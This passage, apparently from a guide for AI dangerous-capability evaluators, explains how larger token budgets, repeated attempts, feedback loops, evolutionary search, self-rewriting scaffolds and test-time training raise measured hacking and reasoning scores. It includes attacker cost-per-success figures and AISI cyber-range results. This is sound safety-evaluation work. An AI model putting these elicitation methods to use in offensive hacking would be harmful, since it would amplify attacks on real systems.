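In one of the two feedback conditions, the model received the same confirmation after every submission that its answer had been saved. In the other, which McFadyen and colleagues call oracle feedback, it was told whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, its partial score.

Correctness feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Between the first submission and the best result later in the run, scores rose by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

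Feedback seems to help by signaling that an answer is wrong, which prompts the model to keep looking. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended with the model repeating itself. On that benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs took slightly more submissions with feedback than without.

Real users may not get feedback on whether a model's answers are correct. A hacker can usually see whether an attempt worked, but someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might learn that a step was wrong only after weeks in a laboratory, and might not learn which step. An evaluator who provides perfect feedback on biology questions therefore measures what the model could do for someone who already has the answers.

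The condition without feedback is also more generous than it looks, because McFadyen and colleagues credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. A real user would have to know which one to trust. When they scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks, most steeply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

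A user who can't check the answers could ask another model to pick the best one, and a small pilot suggested that this recovers much of the lost performance on some benchmarks. Majority voting among the answers is another option, but METR cites earlier research in which it stopped helping after several hundred samples, and it has failed to help in biology tests.

Repeated submissions also create more opportunities for a wrong answer to pass. McFadyen and colleagues excluded the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model with many submissions could guess the right answers. They also checked the model that graded the answers and found that it accepted one of 2,186 wrong submissions. At that rate, about 0.05%, false passes would add at most half a percentage point to the score over ten attempts, but could add nearly five points over a hundred.

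### One long attempt or several short ones

An actor with 100 million tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several short ones. The standard measure of the second strategy is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. If an evaluator has made n runs and c of them succeeded within the smaller budget, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. In the hacking example, three of the ten runs succeeded within 20 million tokens. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs from ten, 21 include only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or 92%. A single run using the same 100 million tokens would have succeeded only 40% of the time. Twenty runs of 5 million tokens each would all have failed, since no run succeeded that early.

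McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison for each of their main benchmarks, with ten short runs sharing the budget of one long run:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
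| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, where a real user would find it hardest to identify the successful attempt. On tasks that require many steps, each run needs millions of tokens before extra runs are worthwhile. In an extreme case, The Last Ones, AISI reports that no model completed the task with a budget below 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million each would have made every model look incapable of it.

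The better strategy can change at much smaller budgets too. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 fifteen hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80% and a single agent that revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 78% and the revising agent solved 93%.

Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator estimating a ceiling should therefore try both and report the higher score at each total budget.

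### How the budget changes hacking results

The clearest evidence that ordinary budgets are too small comes from tests of hacking. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by AISI and Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, and they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

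Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time AISI doubled the token budget. To illustrate what this could mean for a safety decision, AISI describes a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is about 18 points per tenfold increase, enough to push a model past a capability threshold without any change to it or its tools.

At AISI's 50-million-token limit, runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. At AISI's average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, a small sum for a developer deciding whether to release a model. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and that results from METR suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

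AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate (AISI uses 80%). For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. For the best models available in July 2026, it increased from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

A rise from 2 to 14 hours is a factor of seven, or about 2.8 doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives a February estimate that horizons measured at 2.5 million tokens were doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, 2.8 doublings take about 13 months. An evaluator using the smaller budget would therefore see roughly the ability that the larger budget would have shown a year earlier.

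Thirteen months may be too long, because progress has sped up. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the February trend. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives AISI's newer doubling times as 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million. At the newer 2.5-million-token rate, 2.8 doublings take six to eight months. The trend is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so an evaluator who always uses the smaller one will underestimate both current ability and its growth rate.

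The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 4-hour one. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human expert 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is outside the range of the test. AISI said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. It sensibly kept the cap to follow the trend across models over time, but capped results are a poor way to estimate a ceiling.

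*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours after the testers reran its failures with 10 million tokens. Some of that increase probably came from the second attempt itself, since the model didn't have to repeat its successes.

Small token budgets affect long tasks most. AISI compared human completion times with the fewest tokens any agent had needed, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens scaled as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. The scatter around this trend was wide, but a fixed budget will tend to cut off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most in dangerous capability tests.

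Newer models also seem to benefit more from additional computation. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark in this analysis, and on most benchmarks they also solved those tasks more reliably. So evaluators can't assume that a budget at which last year's models stopped improving is large enough for this year's.

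### Cost per success

AISI and Irregular recommend reporting cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded, because a success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend. METR describes an equivalent measure from earlier research, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. This gives the average amount an actor would spend making independent attempts until one succeeds.

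In the hacking example, suppose a million tokens cost $1 and each run stops when it succeeds or reaches the cap. The evaluator can then calculate the cost per success for several caps:

| Cap per run | Successes out of ten | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 0 | $50 | none succeeded |
| 10 million | 1 | $98 | $98 |
| 20 million | 3 | $178 | $59 |
| 50 million | 4 | $378 | $95 |
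| 100 million | 4 | $678 | $170 |

AISI found the same pattern on its difficult tasks. The cost per success is high when the cap is too low for the model to finish, falls as a higher cap lets more runs succeed, and rises again as the evaluator pays to continue runs that can no longer succeed. AISI suggests that finding the cap with the lowest cost per success helps an evaluator avoid wasting money.

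The lowest point is a good estimate of what a sensible attacker would pay, but it can be a bad place to stop when testing for a capability ceiling. In the example, it falls at 20 million tokens, where the success rate is 30%, so an evaluator who stopped there would not learn that the model can reach 40%. Stopping there could miss even more across many tasks, because the hardest tasks may have no successes at the cap that is cheapest for the rest. An attacker with one very valuable target might be willing to pay $95 instead of $59.

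A low cost per run doesn't necessarily mean a low cost per success. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But on average the two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, stalled well before the end of the attack. If a model never finishes, more runs add to the cost without producing a success.

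An attack that one model fails at every time may be affordable with a later model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a harder simulated network, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke in on every run that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found that successful runs cost substantially less than with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

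These runs were also long, with a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures.

### Choosing where to stop

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the token budget until the set of tasks within the model's reach stops growing, so that a low score reflects a lack of ability rather than a lack of tokens. It hasn't yet published a formula, but its results suggest a reasonable starting point. If the most efficient successful run on a 20-hour task like The Last Ones takes at least 30 million tokens, the trend in token use with human completion time implies at least 50 to 60 million for a 40-hour task. The evaluator should allow considerably more, since most runs won't be as efficient as the best one.

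From there, the evaluator can keep doubling the cap and recalculating the slope until the curve flattens or the cost exceeds what the specified actor would pay. The cost will often exceed a lone criminal's budget before the curve flattens, but if the actor is a state, the evaluator may run out of money before either happens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks.

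Evaluators can report the result using METR's description of an agent's ability as a function, s(x), that gives the score for each amount of spending x. METR says that x should include every cost, so an attacker's rented servers count as well as the tokens. The plateau score is a convenient summary, but METR points out that it has no clear meaning if the curve never flattens. In that case, the evaluator can report the slope along with the score at each actor's spending limit. METR also describes using the curve to find the spending needed for a given score. If that score is a capability threshold, the result is the price of crossing it, which a decision-maker can compare with what different actors could afford.

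If token prices fall to a tenth, every actor can afford ten times as many tokens. In AISI's illustration, each tenfold increase in tokens adds 18 points, so a lone criminal who could reach 30% this year could reach 48% after the price drop with the same model and budget. An evaluator can read the new score off the existing curve if they have already tested at ten times the criminal's current token budget. If they stopped at the current budget, they have to extrapolate or run the test again.

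## Testing with feedback loops that leave the weights unchanged

An actor who makes ten independent attempts may repeat the same mistake in each one. A feedback loop avoids this by carrying results, or lessons drawn from them, into the next attempt. The simplest version is telling the model whether its last submission was correct. More elaborate loops store hundreds of past attempts, rewrite the model's instructions or rewrite the scaffold itself.

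### A 2024 result that better tools overturned

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could exploit flaws in short, computer-generated programs. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its input. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models weren't yet proficient at writing exploits.

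Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, published the twentyfold improvement mentioned earlier, using the same model. The original prompt had shown the model a whole source file and required a single input string, with no written reasoning. Their framework, Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts to build precise inputs and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps, and the framework checked the solution automatically. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten.

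More attempts alone wouldn't have produced this. When Glazunov and Brand ran the original prompt 20 times per task, GPT-4 Turbo reached only 0.20, entirely from partial solutions worth half marks. The case is often misdescribed because of this partial credit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, for example, says GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws, but 0.05 was an average score.

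Weaker models gained much less. With 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with the old prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in Naptime, but as much as 0.72 after the testers added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

A twentyfold jump is much less likely today because these models are long obsolete and the hacking tests described earlier already give models tools and many turns.

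### Evolutionary search

In evolutionary search, new attempts build on earlier ones, which Naptime's separate attempts didn't do. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which is designed to improve computer programs (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and a function that scores any program automatically. The scaffold then picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and shows them to the model with their scores. The model proposes edits. The scaffold applies them, runs and scores the new program, stores it in the database, and repeats the process. The scaffold favours high-scoring programs but keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

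AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years. Novikov and colleagues don't say how much this cost, but they report that thousands of model outputs are enough and that using around 100 hours of computing to score one candidate is feasible.

An experiment tested whether the stored attempts mattered by giving the model the same starting program every time. With the same computing budget, the results were significantly worse on both problems tested.

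Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a smaller advantage. They spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve is closed, so they used a similar open system, ShinkaEvolve. Independent samples from the model beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. A simple loop, which showed the model randomly chosen earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Showing the model earlier work therefore seems to help, while elaborate rules for choosing which work to show add little.

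ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and $20 is a small budget for a state or a large company. On one of the nine problems, which asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, the $20 methods found arrangements of at most 438 spheres. AlphaEvolve found one with 593, probably with far more money and expert guidance. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets and cite later work that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't use their scores as a ceiling for a wealthy actor.

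Expert guidance can matter more than the search. On another problem, where lower values are better, every search method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered more possibilities, every method reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months determining which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. An attacker without that expertise may get much less from the same software.

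The software is easy to obtain. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source alternative that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, another open-source system, and contrasts this kind of search with TTT-Discover, which trains the model's weights on the problem being solved.

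### Rewriting prompts and notes

Better instructions can help a model with many problems, while a solution to one problem may be useless for the next. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that automates writing such instructions. The program runs the current prompt on a few training tasks and collects the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text feedback, such as an error message. A model reads this record, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the program tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool.

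The program chooses the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one validation task. This keeps a prompt that solves an unusual task available for revision even if its average score is poor. When the budget runs out, the program returns the prompt with the best average score.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning that used 24,000 attempts to update the weights of Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Across six tasks, GEPA scored 6% higher on average and used up to 35 times fewer attempts, or roughly 700 in the best case. Reinforcement learning reduces each attempt to a number, whereas the model can learn from an error message which step failed. An actor without access to the weights can therefore sometimes match or exceed the results of a modest training run.

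Written lessons don't automatically help. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of "skills", reusable instructions that an agent loads when needed. Skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by models gave no measurable gain. GEPA probably does better partly because it discards any revision that doesn't raise the score. Chen and colleagues survey later work that also tests and revises skills, to close the gap between those written by models and those written by people.

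*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for dangerous capabilities. A hacking agent built on an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, attempted tasks from a high-school security competition. After each failure, the model read the record of the failed attempt and its own earlier revisions, then rewrote the task prompt for another try. This took only one extra model call per attempt.

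The agent at first scored 58% with a single attempt. Using eight hours on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%. Part of that gain came from having more attempts, but prompt rewriting also beat independent attempts that used the same amount of compute, so the lessons themselves helped. The test had only 36 tasks and used one model that is now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models.

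### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

A loop can also change the tools, memory and control flow around the model. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an agent that edits its own code. It is named after an older theoretical machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. According to Chen and colleagues, the Darwin version instead tests each modification on coding benchmarks and keeps an archive of modified agents.

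*AIProver* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical proofs. A coding agent rewrites the scaffold while the model stays fixed, and a tree records every version with its score and the details of its failures. The coding agent sees the rejected versions as well as the successful ones, so it can avoid repeating changes that have already failed.

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) describes another system that changes only the tools. A strong model proposed features for the software through which agents use a proof checker, and the researchers kept those that improved smaller models' results. On held-out problems, four models from two families had higher success rates, at lower cost and in less time, with the new tools than with either a bare connection to the checker or an established set of tools. A scaffold improved with one model can therefore help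 others, so people have reason to share it.

Results on scaffold design are mixed. Gideoni and colleagues examined automated searches for scaffolds that answer competition mathematics questions. They estimate that a typical published search, covering about 50 scaffolds, cost $300. On new questions, every search method in their first comparison did worse than a majority vote, in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. Evaluators should test cheap methods like this before treating an expensive scaffold's score as the ceiling.

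Wei and colleagues found that the small hacking model could improve its own workflow without help from a stronger model. However, the results varied widely from one version to the next, and the search used much more computing power than prompt rewriting. Prompt rewriting was the greater risk when computing power was limited.

### What makes feedback useful

Chen and colleagues conclude that the quality of a loop's feedback limits how well the loop works. They cite research showing that models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside information, and may change a right answer to a wrong one. How much the outside information helps depends on how quickly it arrives and how accurate and detailed it is.

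The speed of feedback determines how many rounds an actor can complete. Five hundred successive rounds take a little over eight hours if each test takes a minute, but about 19 years if each takes two weeks in a laboratory. A laboratory could run 50 experiments at once and finish all 500 in 20 weeks, but the model would then learn from results only ten times.

False test results can send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate solutions work, and a test passes all of those and 5% of the rest. About 60 candidates pass, but only one in six works, and the loop will build on the other 50 as well. Checking for a captured flag, the secret text that proves a break-in on a practice target, almost never gives a false pass.

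Detailed feedback matters because a model told only that it failed has to guess what to change. In software, an error message or a debugger can help narrow down what to change. Chen and colleagues mention work that goes further by predicting which lines of a program probably contain the error.

Software and much of hacking score well on all three. An attacker can download a copy of a program and test exploits against it thousands of times. Attackers have less room for error on live systems. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist, such as an account that locks after several failed logins. Against the second kind, an attacker has to refine the method on a replica and may get only one try at the real target. An evaluator who lets the agent restart a simulated company network freely is therefore estimating the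 ceiling for an attacker who has a good replica.

Laboratory biology is much harder to run as a feedback loop, because a mistake may take weeks to appear and the result may not show which step caused it. Novikov and colleagues place tasks that need manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope, and note that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated.

An evaluator could instead have an expert or another model grade written protocols. This gives fast feedback, but the loop will improve whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what works in a laboratory. A more realistic test would give the model a few rounds of delayed, incomplete results like those a real user could obtain. The evaluator should allow many more rounds for any step that has a reliable simulation. Slow feedback is a reason to expect smaller gains from loops in biology today, but the difference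 will shrink as laboratories automate more experiments.

### Running the test

The evaluator has to keep the tasks used to improve the loop separate from those used to measure it:

1. Divide the tasks into a development set and a held-out set of similar difficulty. Wei and colleagues used 54 and 36. Near-duplicates should go in the same set, or the loop may learn the answers to held-out tasks.
2. Improve the prompts, notes, tools and scaffold on the development tasks. Record the tokens, money and expert time this takes.
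3. Freeze everything, including the model version, the stored notes and the rule for stopping.
4. Run the frozen loop on the held-out tasks, with only the feedback that the specified actor would have. Clear anything it learns between tasks, unless that actor could carry lessons from one target to the next.
5. Run independent attempts on the same held-out tasks at the same token cost per task.

In the fourth step, the loop can still learn during a task, for example by trying an exploit, reading the error and trying again, as an attacker would. Freezing the loop prevents the evaluator from redesigning it after seeing the held-out results.

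The final comparison gives the loop's contribution at a budget of B tokens per task:

gain(B) = S<sub>loop</sub>(B) − S<sub>independent</sub>(B)

In the invented hacking test, the loop scored 55% for $15,000 and ten attempts per task scored 42% for $2,000. The 13-point difference reflects both the loop and spending 7.5 times as much. If $15,000 of independent attempts would score 50%, the loop contributes only 5 points. The ceiling for an actor with $15,000 and the loop is still 55%, but someone with the same money who can't build scaffolds could reach 50%.

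The token count must include the calls that write lessons, grade attempts or summarise the history. Loops also tend to use more input tokens than independent attempts, because the model rereads past work. *TurboEvolve* (2026) handles this by matching input tokens, output tokens and total tokens in separate comparisons. If input and output tokens have different prices, the evaluator should also match total cost.

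Both methods also need the same background information. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on a circle-packing problem with expert hints in the prompt, and it found the best published result for that system every time. With minimal hints, it did so in one of three runs. If only the loop had received the expert hints, their effect would have been mistaken for the loop's.

Evaluators should report the cost of developing the loop separately, because an actor can spread it over many targets or avoid it by downloading a finished scaffold.

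### How tuning on the test tasks inflates the score

Suppose an evaluator tries 50 scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and each scaffold has a 30% chance of solving any task. None is better than the others, but luck will separate their scores. The standard deviation of each score is:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The best of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations, or about 10 points, above the mean. The evaluator would therefore report a winning score of about 40%, although the winner's expected score on new tasks is still 30%. If the capability threshold were 35%, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model had crossed it.

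Gideoni and colleagues found this pattern in real searches. Scaffolds chosen on one year's competition questions lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's. The later questions were probably harder, but majority voting, which involved no search, lost only about 5%. The researchers also retested the chosen scaffolds on the original questions, with ten runs instead of three, and the scores were lower than those first reported.

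Testing every scaffold many times would remove most of the noise but cost too much. One proposal is to screen all the scaffolds on a small test and retest the top fifth on more samples, at an estimated half the cost of using the larger test throughout. For the final score, it recommends at least 300 questions, counting repeats, and a 95% confidence interval. Repeating questions reduces the effect of luck on each answer but can't show whether the scaffold works on different kinds of task, so the held-out set still needs variety.

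A second source of inflation is information about particular tasks. If the stored notes record that a test server has a weak password, the agent will break into that server more often without having become better at hacking. To detect this, evaluators need to test the agent on a held-out target rather than on the same server again.

Tuning on a target is legitimate when the only question is whether the system can succeed on that target. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method is correct regardless of how many attempts it took to find, and an attacker who needs weeks of tuning to break into one valuable network has still broken in. An evaluator concerned about such an attacker should let the loop run on each held-out target for as long as the attacker could run it, to estimate what a determined attacker can do against a single target. The evaluator should report that result next to the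 score from a short run of the frozen loop, which estimates what a shared scaffold can do against many new targets.

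## Testing with weight updates on the task itself

In a feedback loop, a model learns about its target only through the text it rereads. Test-time training also changes the model's weights to suit that one target. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Build a small training set from the task, for example from worked examples in the instructions or from the model's own scored attempts.
2. Take some gradient steps on a LoRA adapter.
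3. Answer the task with the adapter attached.
4. Discard the adapter, so that the next task starts from the original model.

If actors can change the weights, the evaluator has to find out how much weight updates improve performance beyond what extra attempts and feedback loops already achieve.

### Early results on ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Language models did badly on ARC in 2024. GPT-4o, for example, scored 9%.

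Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, used each puzzle's worked examples as training data. They hid one pair at a time and trained the model to predict it from the others. They also rotated, flipped and recoloured the grids, producing up to 250 training examples per puzzle. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each puzzle. Without the transformed copies, accuracy fell by 55% in relative terms. Sharing one adapter across all puzzles lowered it by 24%.

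On 80 puzzles, a model with 1 billion weights improved from 5% to 29%. On the full public set of 400, a model with 8 billion weights improved from 18.3% to 47.1%. The second result also used a voting scheme to choose among answers, so the weight updates may not account for all of the improvement.

Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) measured the effect of the updates separately in *Product of Experts with LLMs*. Updates raised a different 8-billion-weight model's score from 18.3% to 44.5%, and better ways of generating and choosing guesses then raised it to 71.6%. The updates contributed about half of the total gain.

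Training took an average of 12 seconds per puzzle for a 3-billion-weight model and 51 seconds for the larger one, on a single consumer graphics card (an Nvidia RTX 4090). At the rental price Franzen and colleagues assumed, 51 seconds costs half a cent, and the whole procedure costs about 2 cents per puzzle, or $8 for all 400 puzzles. The models first needed 15 and 98 hours respectively of general ARC training on an H100 processor. At about $3 an hour, 98 hours costs roughly $300. As with a scaffold, an actor can avoid this development cost by downloading the finished model.

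OpenAI's o3 later scored 82.8% on the same puzzles, at about $17 each. The small model had come within 11 points of that for less than a hundredth of the price. ARC research has since moved to a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3 solved only 4% of the ARC-AGI-2 problems in 2025, and *ARCANA* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer systems built for that set. The early results show that weight updates can be cheap and effective for small models, but not how much a current frontier model would gain.

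Weight updates can also make a model worse at some tasks. Akyürek and colleagues tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, with ten worked examples for each. Average accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8%, but accuracy on evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. They suggest that updates help most when a task has unfamiliar structure and least when it requires step-by-step calculation. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that the method is often unstable in practice and proposes choosing the number of updates to avoid overfitting to the prompt. A drop in accuracy doesn't lower the capability ceiling, since an actor who notices it can return to the original model.

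### Training without known answers

ARC puzzles come with solved examples, but many tasks don't. Zuo and colleagues used the model's own majority vote instead, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers each question 64 times, and the program treats the most common answer as correct. It then rewards the attempts that gave this answer and updates the weights.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of easier problems. The updated model's average attempt was more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the majority-vote score isn't a ceiling for an actor who can train the model.

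Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Before training, a smaller model scored 25.9% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 22.3% on the hardest, which suggests question difficulty wasn't its main problem. After training, it scored 71.2% and 39.2%. Its answers to the easiest questions also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620, with a limit of 3,072.

A model can learn from its own mistaken votes because many of the resulting rewards are still correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, but ten attempts give the answer 7 three times and seven other wrong answers once each. The program wrongly rewards the three 7s but correctly withholds the reward from the other seven attempts. Zuo and colleagues found that the majority answer on AIME was initially right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

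That 92% is less reassuring than it looks, because the few wrong rewards all push the model towards the same wrong answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer is the majority answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a model's systematic bias towards a wrong answer generally cannot be identified without outside information.

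The results most relevant to dangerous knowledge are those on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Across the six models in Zuo and colleagues' main comparison, score changes ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points, far less than in mathematics. Voting can make a model more consistent, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out that this works for mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not for its coding tests. Two laboratory protocols written in free text would almost never match.

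TTRL also trains on a whole benchmark at once, with up to 80 passes through the questions. Its results therefore show what an actor could gain by adapting a model to a batch of similar tasks, which may be more than they could gain by adapting it to a single task.

### Searching for one exceptional solution

The strongest results for training on a single problem come from TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, published in January 2026. It takes a written description of a problem and a program that scores any proposed solution. The model is gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each of the 50 steps works as follows:

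1. The program chooses eight earlier solutions from an archive.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, or 512 attempts in all.
3. The program runs and scores every attempt and updates the archive.
4. It takes one gradient step on a LoRA adapter, using the whole batch.

At the end, the program returns the best solution from any step. The trained model was only a means of finding it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score of the attempts. Someone looking for a record doesn't need a good average, because thousands of poor attempts do no harm if one is outstanding. For each starting solution, TTT-Discover therefore maximises:

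J<sub>β</sub> = log(average of e<sup>βR</sup>)

R is the score of an attempt, and β controls how much extra weight high-scoring attempts get. When β is close to zero, training favours much the same attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning. As β grows, the best attempt gets most of the weight.

Suppose one version of the model scores 6 every time, while another scores 4 on nine attempts out of ten and 10 on the tenth. Their averages are 6 and 4.6, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors the first. With β = 1, J is 6 for the first version and about 7.7 for the second, so TTT-Discover favors the second.

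A fixed β worked poorly. If it is too large early on, training becomes unstable, and if it is too small later, the model learns almost nothing from the tiny improvements that remain. The program therefore adjusts β for each starting solution, aiming for weights as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts counted equally and the other half didn't count. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

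To choose which solutions to extend, the program gives each solution *s* a priority:

priority(*s*) = Q(*s*) + c · r · P(*s*) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(*s*))

Q(*s*) is the best score the program has reached by extending *s*, or the score of *s* itself if the program hasn't extended it yet. P(*s*) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the total number of extensions, and n(*s*) is the number of times the program has extended *s* or its descendants. Finally, r is the range of scores in the archive, and c is a constant set to 1.

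For example, suppose r is 0.5 and T is 24. Solution A has led to a score of 0.80, has a P of 0.10 and has had 20 extensions. Solution B scores 0.70, has a P of 0.08 and has had no extensions. A's priority is about 0.81 and B's is 0.90, so the program tries B. If three extensions of B reach only 0.72, B's priority falls to about 0.77 and A again has the higher priority. The program can therefore try weaker solutions without using much of its budget on them.

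### Results in four fields

The table compares TTT-Discover with the best results known when Yuksekgonul and colleagues published. It also includes the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, the same number that TTT-Discover made.

| Problem | Better score | Best human | Best earlier AI | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
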